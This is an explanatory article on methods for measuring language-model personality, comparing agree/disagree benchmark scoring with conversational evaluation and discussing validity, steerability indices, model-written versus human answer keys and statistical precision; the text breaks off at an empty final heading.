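# Agree/disagree scoring and conversational evaluation in measuring the personality of language models

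## What a personality measurement of a language model measures

Personality tests for language models describe how a model tends to behave, using methods that psychologists first developed for people. Researchers and AI companies use them to compare models, to check that a chatbot keeps to its intended character, and to see how well a model can play a particular person. The tester can show the model short statements and record whether it agrees with each, which is quick and easy to score. Or the tester can talk with the model for several exchanges and rate what it does, which takes more work and depends more on the rater's judgement. This choice arose in the design of a benchmark for steerability, which is how far prompts, examples or training move a model towards a given character.

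Agree/disagree scoring and conversational evaluation can give opposite results for the same model. Suppose a developer instructs a model to be reserved. It answers "disagree" to the statement "I enjoy large parties", but then chats effusively for ten turns, using many exclamation marks and asking eager questions. Which observation measures its personality depends on what the tester set out to measure.

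### Terms from personality psychology

A trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way. The standard description of human personality, the Big Five, has five broad traits. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) defines each by its two poles: openness (intellectual curiosity versus conventionality), conscientiousness (organization versus carelessness), extraversion (sociability versus reserve), agreeableness (cooperation versus antagonism) and neuroticism (emotional volatility versus stability). Someone who starts conversations with strangers and spends every weekend with other people would score high on extraversion.

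A self-report is a subject's answer to a question about its own tendencies, such as a model's answer of "disagree" to a statement about parties. A behaviour sample is text that a model writes in response to an ordinary request and that a rater then scores. For example, a rater might score how outgoing a model sounds in a note declining an invitation. The rater may be a person or a second language model, called an LLM judge.

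A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result. A questionnaire is unreliable if the order of the questions changes the score, and *LLMs and Personalities* found substantial changes in scores when the questions in two standard inventories were shuffled. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites recent evidence that newer models' scores still change with the wording and order of the questions and with the preceding conversation.

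A measurement is valid to the extent that it measures what the tester intends. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models often said yes both to "I am introverted" and to "I am extraverted", so a tester could learn little about extraversion from either answer. Newer models show a subtler form of this problem. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), Meyer, Garcia and Wulff gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 models and traced 81–90% of the variation between models to a habit of answering towards one end of the scale whatever the statement. The share was 9–16% in a human sample of about 21,000. Five of the 56 models gave the same number for every item. Their answers were perfectly consistent but useless for measuring personality, so a tester cannot take reliability as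 a sign of validity.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, applied psychology's three standard requirements for a valid score. A score for a trait should rise and fall with scores on a different test of the same trait (convergent validity), relate much less to tests of other traits (discriminant validity), and relate to outside criteria as theory predicts (criterion validity). They tested 18 models and concluded that some of them, mostly larger ones trained to follow instructions, gave reliable and valid scores under specific prompts. However, the outside criteria were eleven more questionnaires that the same models filled in, so meeting the third requirement mainly shows that a model's answers agree with its other answers. They also checked whether traits that the models were prompted to show appeared in social media posts the models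 wrote, which is closer to measuring behaviour. Later work, including *The Personality Illusion* (2025), found a gap between what models report about themselves and how they act.

Some of that gap would exist in people too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that human correlations between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed about 0.20. One lively evening does not refute a reserved person's description of herself, and a single mismatch like the one about parties proves just as little about a model. Showing that a model's self-description is wrong takes many statements and many conversations.

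### Three objects of measurement

The simplest thing to measure is a model's default character, meaning how it behaves when nobody has assigned it a persona (a described character or person whose views and manner it should take on). Most chatbots have such a default. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first train a model to predict text of every kind, which enables it to play many characters, and then train it further to play one, a helpful "Assistant". Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concedes that even the people shaping this Assistant do not fully know who it is. The model cannot pass or fail this kind of measurement, because there is no target character for it to match. To succeed, the measurement must find a tendency that recurs on other days and in other tasks and that distinguishes this model from others.

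Measuring a model's personality from its conversations takes a wide sample. Lu and colleagues ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with three models and used the models' internal activations to track how close each stayed to the Assistant persona. The models stayed close during coding and writing help but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. A tester who sampled only coding sessions would have reported a very steady character. Using real conversations helps but does not remove the difficulty. Anthropic studied the values Claude expresses in 309,815 real conversations and summarized the differences along four axes. The Decoder notes that these axes account for only about 15% of the variation left after controlling for task, topic and the user's own values. The study also relied on a Claude model to assign the value labels.

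Fidelity to an assigned persona is different because the model can be compared with a description. The model succeeds if its behaviour matches that description whatever the topic of conversation. The match may be entirely in manner. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to take on eleven personas and asked one of the models where to buy steroids. Its caring and sarcastic versions both declined to help, so a scorer who recorded only whether the model refused would have found no difference between them. But the caring version gently suggested healthier approaches, while the sarcastic version joked about the next Arnold Schwarzenegger.

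The last object of measurement is adaptation to a particular user. The model usually answers without a description of that user. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), written descriptions of a preferred manner (one warm and light-hearted, another impersonal, with no small talk) guide the critic and teacher during training, but the learned components do not receive them when the system is in use. Success means that the replies suit this user and would have been different for someone with other preferences. Success can vary a good deal between users. The assistant in *ProPerSim* (2025), trained on simulated users, scored about 3.8 with a user who liked simple creative suggestions at regular hours, but only about 2.5 with one who wanted argumentative material early in the morning and introspective material after nine at night.

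How to interpret the reserved model's behavior depends on what is being tested. As a test of fidelity, the ten effusive turns are a failure, and the "disagree" shows at most that the model can work out what a reserved person would say. As a test of default character, both observations are nearly useless because the instruction to be reserved affects them. The chattiness may be the default coming back, but the tester would have to remove the instruction to find out. To test adaptation to a person, the tester would need to know who the model was talking to, since that person may have liked an effusive style.

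### Adaptation and pattern matching

Personality adaptation is a change in behaviour towards a target persona or person that holds on new topics, in new formats and in later turns. A model can also score well by pattern matching, where it only extends the examples it was shown. For example, a model might be shown six of a reserved woman's answers, all "disagree" to statements about parties and crowds, and then be asked about being the centre of attention. It can easily answer "disagree" by continuing the pattern, without having learned anything more general about her. Telling the two apart requires tests where the examples give no help, but not a theory of what goes on inside the model.

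The tester should therefore change the topic but keep the task the same. If the woman's reserve is really guiding the model, it should show in a complaint about a refund as well as in remarks about parties. The task has to stay the same because it also affects behaviour. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), model agents with a high-agreeableness persona reached agreement in 20% of negotiations, compared with around 10% for agents with low extraversion or low neuroticism, but a collaborative survival exercise produced more agreement generally. An agent that seemed accommodating there might only have been doing what the exercise required.

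The trait should also appear when nobody asks about it. A question such as "Are you reserved?" reveals what the tester is looking for. Maiya and colleagues avoided this by telling a model to adopt one of two single-word traits without revealing its choice, then giving it ordinary requests from real users. An LLM judge guessed the chosen trait from the reply. Across 25,000 such replies, they could rank about 150 traits by how strongly the model favoured each. The average correlation between the rankings of their three models was 0.44 before the persona training and 0.87 afterwards. This is decent evidence that the training gave the models much the same character, and it does not rely on their self-descriptions. The prompt still names two traits, however, so the behaviour is not entirely unprompted.

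It is hard to establish that a persona lasts into later turns. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* warns that a persona which passes a questionnaire may not persist through a long interaction, and does not claim that its own questionnaire check shows persistence. Lu and colleagues found that how Assistant-like a reply was depended most strongly on the user's latest message, and much less on how Assistant-like the model had been the turn before. A persona may therefore last through ten turns of help with a spreadsheet only because none of the messages would dislodge it, so a test of persistence needs to include some that might.

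The remaining mark is that the behaviour follows the individual target instead of a stereotype, and for this Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, supply a measure of caricature. They asked GPT-4 to write on a topic as a member of some group, and again as an unmarked "person". A classifier then tried to tell the two sets of texts apart. If it could not, the persona had made no detectable difference and there was nothing to caricature. If it could, they measured exaggeration. They built an axis in the space of text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), running from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona, and computed

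$$E = \frac{s_{pt} - s_{t}}{s_{p} - s_{t}}$$

where $s$ is the average similarity of a set of texts to the persona end of the axis: $s_{pt}$ for the persona writing on the topic, $s_t$ for the unmarked person writing on the topic, and $s_p$ for the persona writing with no topic at all. At 0 the persona writes about computers the way anyone would. At 1 it writes about computers as if the only subject were its own identity, which is roughly what happened when GPT-4 played a nonbinary person discussing computers and electronics. Political and marginalized groups came out as especially open to caricature, as did general, uncontroversial topics.

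A good portrayal would be distinguishable without being exaggerated. Even that isn't enough when the target is one person, because a text can avoid caricaturing a group and still sound nothing like the individual. For example, if a reserved woman loves karaoke, a test of adaptation to her should include karaoke.

### Whether "personality" is the right word

Some researchers think none of this should be called personality. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) checked the published evidence on language models against six characteristics that psychologists commonly use to define personality traits. Traits are internal factors, stable over time, and consistent across situations; they also describe how individuals differ, influence and predict behaviour, and summarize that behaviour well. The review found that language models did not fully meet any of the six.

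Each verdict is "not fully met", but the strength of the evidence varies widely. The verdict is best supported for descriptive summaries. An item such as "I leave my belongings around" means nothing for a system without belongings, models often refuse such items, and their answers differ in structure from human ones. On differences between individuals, most models give the same flattering profile, high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. The evidence on internal factors and on behaviour is mixed. There is little evidence either way on stability over time, because the studies that found similar scores on repetition did not report test–retest coefficients.

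The verdict on consistency across situations has a different weakness. Zierahn and colleagues count models' readiness to take on whatever personality a prompt assigns as evidence against consistency. This is a fair objection to a claim about default character, but someone testing persona fidelity hopes to find that ability.

The same researchers followed with an experiment in July, *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), in which they gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits collapsed into one, with correlations of 0.92 or more. This is much better evidence than the review had, and it makes ranking models by their questionnaire scores hard to justify.

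Models may still have lasting tendencies. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, ignored self-reports and looked for traits in the recorded work of 80 models on tasks such as dialogue, software engineering and research. They analysed 27,803 of 345,667 recorded runs, starting with 318 features of what the models did and how they wrote. To pass, a feature had to recur across instances of a task, rank models similarly on different tasks, and distinguish one model from another. Seventy-nine passed, and these reduced to six factors, including planfulness and talkativeness. The thresholds were not high, since a feature could pass if a tenth of its variance lay between models and its correlation across tasks averaged 0.3. Even so, a trait that was only an impression could fail these tests, and 239 of the features did fail.

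The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. The six factors barely correlated with self-reported Big Five scores (0.07 between extraversion and the "energetic" factor), as the critics would expect. *LLMs Aren't Human* accepts that models may have stable characteristics of their own, such as stylistic tendencies or how strictly they follow instructions, and calls for research into them. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether the word "personality" has so many human associations that using it for models does more harm than good. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) keeps the word but defines it only as patterns of questionnaire responses, with no claim about traits in the human sense. The definition is careful, but few people who read a headline about a narcissistic chatbot will see it.

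Anthropic's *The persona selection model* offers another way to justify the word "personality". It treats the Assistant as a character that the AI system simulates, and argues that we can discuss this character's traits as we discuss Hamlet's, without supposing that Hamlet is real or that the system shares the character's psychology. This view suits tests of persona fidelity, which measure how faithfully a model plays a given character. It settles less about default character, where the open question is whether the Assistant's traits stay the same across conversations.

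## How an agree/disagree benchmark turns statements into a score

An agree/disagree benchmark tests how faithfully a model adopts an assigned persona. Its designers choose a set of personas, collect short statements that each persona would accept or reject, and discard the bad statements. They then steer a model towards one persona, ask it about statements it has not yet seen, and count how many of its answers match the answer key, the list of answers that count as correct. The hardest parts are writing the key and converting the count into a headline score.

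### Choosing personas and writing statements

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic released a collection of persona statements along with a paper on using language models to write test questions. *PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024) describes the collection as 99 personas, each with 500 statements that the persona endorses and 500 that it rejects. Most of these personas are single tendencies or opinions, such as agreeableness, an interest in literature or the belief that the ends justify the means. The agreeableness persona, for example, endorses "It is important to be kind" and rejects "I am cold and aloof".

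Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, count 133 personas in the version of the benchmark they used. Each statement in that version has a label confidence between 0.5 and 1, which is another model's estimate of the probability that the label is correct.

Plastic Labs is a company that builds AI systems to adapt to their users and act for them. Its paper *Evaluating Steerability in Large Language Models* (2024) uses whole characters instead of single traits, with 100 personas drawn from five frameworks: the Myers-Briggs types, the Enneagram, the Big Five, the signs of the zodiac and the Tarot archetypes. The company does not endorse the frameworks as science. It chose them because each tries to cover the full range of human character, and because they are so common in training text that a label like "Leo" works as shorthand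 for a whole description. Personas based on job descriptions, such as "a moving company driver", might not behave differently from one another.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the statements. When it wrote more than five or ten at a time, they drifted away from the persona. Asking for a few at a time in separate runs didn't help much, because the runs produced nearly the same statements. So the designers let it write long batches and filtered the results in two stages. First, a second model, given the same persona, independently judged whether that persona would agree or disagree with each statement, which removed about 10–20% of them. Then the designers compared the embeddings of the remaining statements and dropped any with a cosine similarity above 84% to another. They repeated the cycle until every persona had 30 statements to agree with and 30 to disagree with, for a total of 6,000 across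 all personas.

### Steering the model and counting matches

The easiest way to steer a model is to put some of the persona's answers in the prompt. Plastic Labs used four statements and told the model that it was role-playing someone who agreed with some and disagreed with others. The tester uses only the remaining statements for the test, so the model cannot copy its answers from the prompt.

Choi and Li call the simplest score action consistency. For a test of $m$ statements, it is

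$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\{\hat{a}_i = a_i\}$$

where $\hat{a}_i$ is the model's answer to statement $i$, $a_i$ is the answer in the key, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two match and 0 when they do not. A model that matches the key on 240 of 300 statements scores 80%. Because half of the statements call for "yes" and half for "no", a model that gives one answer to everything scores 50%. This happened to Vicuna, one of their test models, which scored 50.1% without examples because it kept giving the same response.

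Choi and Li's main results are for a Llama-2 model with seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and are now mostly of historical interest. Llama-2 scored 65.5% without examples. The prompt only asked "Is the following statement something you would say?" and never mentioned a persona, so this score measures how often the model's default answers matched the key, not how well it played the personas. Some of the personas resemble a helpful assistant. Choi and Li found that steering the model toward favourable personas such as agreeableness required much smaller changes in its output probabilities than steering it toward psychopathy or narcissism.

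Naming the persona in the prompt lowered the score to 53.9%. A one-sentence description written by the model itself raised it to 74.9%. Three randomly chosen examples with their answers gave 79.7%, and three chosen by the PICLe method gave 88.1%.

PICLe chooses its examples by training a copy of the model on the persona's statements and comparing the copy with the original. For each candidate statement $x$ it computes

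$$\delta(x) = \log p_{\text{persona}}(x) - \log p_{\text{original}}(x)$$

and takes the three statements with the highest values. A high value means that the persona training made the statement much more probable, so it should carry information about the persona that the original model lacked.

A further experiment makes PICLe's selection method look less important. Earlier selection ignored whether the persona endorsed or rejected a statement. When Choi and Li drew examples only from endorsed statements, three random ones gave 91.5%, and a version of PICLe adapted to the same condition reached 93.1%. Most of the improvement over the original random examples therefore came from showing the model three statements the persona agrees with. A model can score well on this test by inferring the trait the examples share and answering accordingly, which is hard to distinguish from pattern matching.

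### Scoring by rank

A model can get a higher raw accuracy because it already resembled the persona before anyone steered it. Plastic Labs partly avoided this problem by comparing each steered system's result on its own persona's test with its results on all the other personas' tests.

The idea comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024), which proposed "trade-off steerable benchmarks." Pluralistic alignment is the goal of making AI systems reflect many human values instead of a single average preference. A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one system can take on different perspectives when steered, rather than marking every answer against one standard. Plastic Labs believed its benchmark was the first to implement the proposal.

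Let $M_p$ be the system after steering towards persona $p$, and let $a_{p,q}$ be its accuracy on the test of persona $q$. The score for $p$ is the percentile rank of $a_{p,p}$ among $a_{p,1}, \dots, a_{p,n}$, meaning how high the system's result on its own persona's test stands among its results on all $n$ tests. Plastic Labs calls this sensitivity (in one passage "sensibility"). The overall steerability score is the average:

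$$\text{steerability}(M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p} f_p(M_p)$$

where $f_p$ is the percentile rank for persona $p$.

This method has an advantage over raw accuracy because a model cannot raise its overall score just by having an agreeable default. A system that completely ignores the steering statements gets the same set of results whichever persona the tester assigns. Personas close to its default character rank high and the others rank low, so the average comes out near 50%.

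The drawback is that a rank discards the size of the accuracies. Take three systems steered to persona A, each with the tests of A, B and C:

| System | Test of A | Test of B | Test of C | Place of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1st |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1st |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 2nd |

The first two systems get the same score for A, although the second is barely better than chance at predicting what A would say. The third is exactly as faithful to A as the first, and scores lower only because it did slightly better on B. If A and B are similar characters, a gap of two points could easily be sampling error, since each test has at most 56 statements after four are used in the prompt.

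Plastic Labs found such neighbours in GPT-4o Mini's results. Systems steered towards each of five personas did well on the tests for the other four, mostly because the personas' statements were about efficiency, planning and keeping to schedules.

The published steerability scores were 80.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 89.9% for GPT-4o Mini and 94.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all models from 2024. The scores reflect how a model's result on the target persona's test ranks against its results on other personas' tests, not the percentage of correct answers. The accompanying plots cover 40 randomly selected personas. With 40 tests, 94.6% means that on average Claude did better on only one or two other personas' tests than on the target's own, while Gemini did better on seven or eight. This is reasonable evidence that four statements push these models in roughly the right direction, but readers would also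 need the raw accuracies to know how often Claude answered as the persona would.

Plastic Labs also reported specificity, which holds the test fixed and compares the systems. It measures whether the system steered to persona A did better on A's test than systems steered to other personas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.92, GPT-4o Mini 0.90 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.85. The company preferred sensitivity for the headline score because it expects similar personas to do well on each other's tests. But this reasoning doesn't account for some tests being easier than others, perhaps because their statements are more clichéd. Those differences can affect sensitivity, which compares results across tests, but not specificity. Reporting both alongside the raw accuracy would require no further testing, because all three come from the same table of results.

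Plastic Labs said it kept to "agree" and "disagree" because binary answers are unambiguous to score. Different personas might interpret a five-point scale differently, so a 4 from one might mean the same as a 5 from another. Free text would need further language processing to turn it into a measurement, and that processing could add its own biases.

Plastic Labs presented the work as an update for discussion at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It asked whether it should move beyond agree/disagree prediction to conversational evaluation, and how it could distinguish true personality adaptation from simple pattern matching. It also wanted a harder test, and said the good results were unsurprising because answering one-off questions is so much like continuing a list of examples. The project's code page, *LLM Steerability Evaluation*, lists no releases and describes the code as still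 under active development.

Other researchers have since built tests that score more than yes-or-no answers. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues include personality as one of three domains and specify the target behaviour at three levels: what to express, how to express it, and how to put it into concrete text.

### Measuring the shift from a baseline

Miehling and colleagues, at IBM, dealt with the default character differently, by measuring the model before and after steering and scoring the change. They place $k$ statements in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) under the heading "You abide by the following principles". They then ask the model whether it would say another statement about the same trait. For example, the prompt might include "It's important to do a thorough job in your work" and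 the question might concern taking a haphazard approach to tasks.

The model's answer is whichever of "yes" and "no" it assigns the higher probability. Each answer adds to the evidence for or against the trait, with a weight of $2(c - 0.5)$, where $c$ is the statement's label confidence. A statement with a confidence of 0.95 has a weight of 0.9, and one with a confidence of 0.5 has a weight of 0. The result is a profile, a probability distribution over how often the model gives the answer typical of the trait.

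The steerability index for pushing the model towards trait $i$ with $k$ statements is

$$\gamma^{+}_{i,k} = \frac{d_0 - d_k}{D}$$

$d_0$ is the distance between the model's profile before steering and the profile of a model that gave every answer in favour of the trait, and $d_k$ is the same distance after steering. $D$ is the distance between the profiles of a model that gave every answer in favour of the trait and one that gave every answer against it. All three are Wasserstein distances, which measure how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The numerator is therefore how much closer steering brought the model to the profile entirely in favour of the trait. A second index measures steering away from the trait in the same way.

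For most purposes, the index is close to the change in the average. Llama-3-8B gave the extraverted answer about 71% of the time before steering. If statements from an extravert raised this to 90%, the index would be about 0.19. If statements from a reserved person lowered it to 20%, the index for that direction would be about 0.51. A negative value would mean the model moved in the opposite direction from the one intended.

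The researchers tested six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 of the personas. With a single steering statement, Llama-3-8B moved by an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it, while IBM's Granite-7B moved by only 0.05 and 0.16. More statements usually moved a model further, but the more capable models levelled off sooner. Miehling and colleagues suggest that these models can infer the intended behaviour from fewer statements, which makes the later ones redundant.

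They concluded that current models resist steering in some directions. The index doesn't quite support this conclusion by itself, because it divides by the whole range rather than the range remaining above or below the model's starting score. Llama-3-8B gave the agreeable answer about 98% of the time before any steering, so its index for greater agreeableness cannot exceed roughly 0.02, however easy the model is to steer. Some of the asymmetry between 0.22 and 0.56 must come from models that started near the top. Dividing by the remaining range would distinguish models that resist steering from those that started near the limit, but the result would be very unstable when that range is tiny.

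The index also covers one trait at a time. It can show that a reserved persona reduced extraverted answers, but not whether it also made the model less agreeable. Plastic Labs' table of every system against every test is better suited to finding such side effects, but the index records the size of the change, which the rank omits.

Miehling and colleagues also compared their scores with some free-form answers. When asked whether it often started arguments, Llama-3-8B normally replied that it was a digital assistant without personal interactions, but after one disagreeable steering statement it claimed to love stirring the pot. GPT-4o judged the replies after three steering statements to be the most agreeable or the most disagreeable, matching the direction of the steering. This evidence is encouraging but slight, because it comes from one model and one trait, and the question was still about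 the model's own habits. The researchers warn that yes/no answers may approximate real behaviour poorly.

### What a model-written answer key tests

All of these scores count how often a model's answers match a key that language models wrote or checked. In Plastic Labs' dataset, for example, a Leo is supposed to agree with "I would gather information systematically, double-checking all details." This answer did not come from a survey of Leos. A survey would hardly have settled the matter, because the star sign serves only as shorthand for a type of character, and no group of people corresponds to the Magician of the Tarot. A model that scores well has matched what GPT-4o associates with "Leo" or "the Magician".

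A measure of the shared stereotype may be all a designer needs. A game developer, for example, may want a recognizable stock character, and a model-written key can measure that with little effort. But using the same score as evidence that a system can adapt to a particular user is a problem.

Filtering with a second model doesn't solve this, because the second model received the same persona label and probably learned similar associations from similar text. It can catch careless statements but will tend to approve a stereotype that both models share. The filter makes the key more consistent but not necessarily valid.

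Filtering may even make the key less lifelike. In the example of the reserved woman who loves karaoke, a filter model told only that she is reserved would very likely reject "I enjoy singing in front of strangers", and the key would lose one of the few statements that distinguish her from reserved people in general. A confidence threshold has much the same effect. Miehling and colleagues kept only statements with a label confidence of at least 0.85 and personas with at least 300 such statements on each side. This cut the 133 personas to 70, and they then reduced the number again to save computation. A model that exaggerates its persona can do very well on the clear-cut statements that remain, and Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study caricature.

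A model may also score higher when another model from the same company wrote the answer key. GPT-4o Mini, for example, might share more of GPT-4o's associations than Claude does. Any such advantage was not large enough to put GPT-4o Mini ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked first.

Plastic Labs asked whether experts should validate its statements. This could help for the Big Five, because a psychologist can judge whether a statement about tidy desks belongs to conscientiousness. But expert validation could not supply the missing facts about an individual.

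### Answer keys from real people

The alternative is to take the answer key from people's own answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk with 1,052 US adults for two hours each. They gave the transcripts to a language model and asked it to predict how each person had responded to items from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour), a Big Five questionnaire and several economic games. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI quotes Park as saying that the participants' answers "basically become our ground truth".

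People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants completed the tasks again two weeks later. This gives a standard against which to judge the model. The normalised accuracy is

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of a person's answers that the model matches}}{\text{share that the person matches on retest}}$$

If a model matches 60 of a woman's 100 answers, and she repeats 80 of the 100 when asked again, the model's normalised accuracy is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Without the division, the model would lose marks for failing to predict answers that she gave partly at random.

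The study's best-known result is that interview-based simulations were 85% accurate on the General Social Survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of individual people, points out that this figure is normalised and is not the share of answers that matched. A later version of the study, still titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported 83% for interviews. The latest version instead reports raw accuracy, which was 69.4% with interviews, compared with 79.5% for the participants' own agreement on retest. Dividing the first average by the second gives about 87%.

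| Version | Demographics only | Interview | Interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, as given in *Identity from the Outside* | about 70% | about 85% | not given |
| Intermediate revision | 74% | 83% | 86% |
| Latest revision (divided averages) | 76% | 87% | 92% |

The interview result has held up fairly well through the revisions, but its advantage over the demographic simulation has shrunk from about 15 points to about 11, or nine points of raw accuracy. That advantage matters more than the 85% for judging adaptation to an individual, because the demographic simulation is given only details like age and sex and can do no better than a well-informed stereotype.

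Normalised accuracy obscures how much the simulations have learned about individuals, because it gives full credit for answers that the stereotype would have got right. A stricter calculation measures improvement over the demographic score. In the latest version, demographics alone reach 60.4% and the participants' retest agreement is 79.5%, a gap of 19.1 points. Interviews close nine of those points, a little under half. Interviews and surveys together reach 72.8% and close about two-thirds, leaving about a third of the gap open.

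The retest figure is not a true ceiling either. If someone has a settled view on every yes/no question but ticks the wrong box 10% of the time, her two sets of answers will agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). A model that always gives her settled view will match 90% of her first answers, so its normalised accuracy will be about 1.10. A score of 1 therefore does not mean that a model has captured everything predictable about a person. The retest also cannot distinguish a wrongly ticked box from a real change of mind over two weeks.

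Model-written keys also describe characters who are more consistent than any real person. Human participants reproduced only about four-fifths of their own survey answers, though those questions often had more than two options. Plastic Labs' filter removed every statement on which its two models disagreed about the persona, which left characters who never waver.

A questionnaire scored against a human key still does not test conduct. As *Identity from the Outside* notes, the study compared recorded answers. It did not test whether a friend could tell the simulation from the person in conversation, or whether the likeness would last. In the study's latest version, interviews and surveys improved predictions of personality traits but not of choices in economic games played for real money. A Scientific American journalist who met her own simulation a week after her interview suspected that such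 agents capture only a narrow, simplified part of a personality.

Other researchers have adopted the basic design. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compared simulations built from demographics with ones that also had some of a person's survey answers, and checked both against real participants' attitudes to retirement. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites Twin-2K-500, a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions. A designer can use these answers as the human key without recruiting anybody.

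Collecting a new key remains expensive, and a two-hour interview yields only about 100 to 150 question-and-answer pairs, according to *InterviewSim* (2026). It instead used public interviews, where people have already answered questions in their own words. This lets researchers compare a model's full replies with a person's real ones, but only for people who give interviews. Simulations based on the interviews generally did better than those based on a biography or the model's existing knowledge, though the margin depended on the method and the judge. Training a model on the interviews captured how people speak but made it less consistent on facts than putting the interviews in the prompt.

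## What binary answers save, and what the answer format distorts

An agree/disagree test costs very little to run, no matter who writes the answer key, because each answer is a single word and scoring it requires no human rater or LLM judge. On a balanced test, random answers would score 50% on average. At temperature zero, a setting at which a model always picks its most probable next word, the same prompt should produce the same answer each time. A developer can therefore give the same statements to two versions of a model and attribute any difference in their answers to the training in between.

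These savings make larger studies possible. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than two million questionnaire answers for *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026) to measure how much scores change when the questions are reordered or reworded. Collecting and scoring two million conversations would cost too much for almost any research project.

### Counting flipped answers

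In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, for example, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wanted AI agents to adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal that gives a blackmailer something harmless to threaten. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the market. If Bob's agent cares just as much about the rival burning $100, the rival can threaten to do that instead, and carrying out the threat won't harm Bob. The risk is that installing such a goal also changes the agent in other ways.

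To check for side effects, the researchers drew 100 statements for each of 22 personas from Perez and colleagues' collection. They asked the models whether they agreed with each statement, with and without the surrogate goal, and measured the share of answers that flipped. The flip rate compares two sets of answers from the same model, so it needs no answer key and can't be distorted by a stereotyped one. It also catches changes that cancel out in the agreement rate, such as when ten answers go from yes to no and ten others go from no to yes.

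Few answers flipped. A single prompt explaining the surrogate goal caused some small changes. A three-step method, which first checks whether a message contains a threat of the harmless kind, caused essentially none. This was almost guaranteed, because persona statements contain no threats and the method therefore passes them to the model unaltered.

Refusals weakened the test considerably. The models, which included the now outdated GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, often declined to give an opinion. To keep the comparison fair, Oesterheld and colleagues discarded every statement that went unanswered in even one combination of model and method, which left only 197 of the 2,200. Of those, 45 concerned willingness to defer to experts, two concerned narcissism and none concerned extraversion, so the test could not have detected any change in extraversion.

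The discarded statements are not a random sample. If a new prompt makes a model refuse a statement it used to answer, the flip count misses that change because it excludes refusals. GPT-4's refusals rose sharply under the single prompt. The researchers noticed because they reported refusal rates alongside flips, and anyone who uses the method should do the same. Even if a model showed no flips in 197 statements, its true flip rate could still be about 1.5%.

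### How precise a cheap score is

If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent statements correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on one of Plastic Labs' 56-statement tests has a margin of error of about 10.5 points, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Across the 5,600 statements for all 100 personas, the margin shrinks to about one point. The benchmark can therefore be quite good for comparing systems overall but nearly useless for deciding whether a model plays a Leo better than a Virgo.

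Comparing two versions of a model takes fewer statements if both answer the same ones. If each version answers a different set of 56 statements and scores around 80%, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 15 points. If both answer the same 56, and one is right and the other wrong on only ten of them, the margin is about 11 points, because the statements on which they do equally well cancel out.

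The one-point margin is too optimistic, because statements about one persona are not fully independent. Five of them may concern tidiness, for example, and a model that mistakes the persona for a messy person will get all five wrong. The embedding filter removed only close duplicates, so related statements like these could remain. The same four examples also precede every question about a persona, so an unlucky choice of examples affects all 56 answers.

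Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of statements by the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of statements per persona and $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's results on two statements about the same persona. With $m = 56$ and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the design effect is 6.5. The 5,600 statements then carry as much information as about 860 independent ones, and the margin is 2.7 points instead of one. A tester who doesn't want to guess $\rho$ can work out the accuracy for each persona and calculate the margin from the spread of those 100 figures. Running the test again at temperature zero doesn't help, since it mostly produces the same answers. Adding personas helps more than adding statements about the personas already there.

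### What yes or no leaves out

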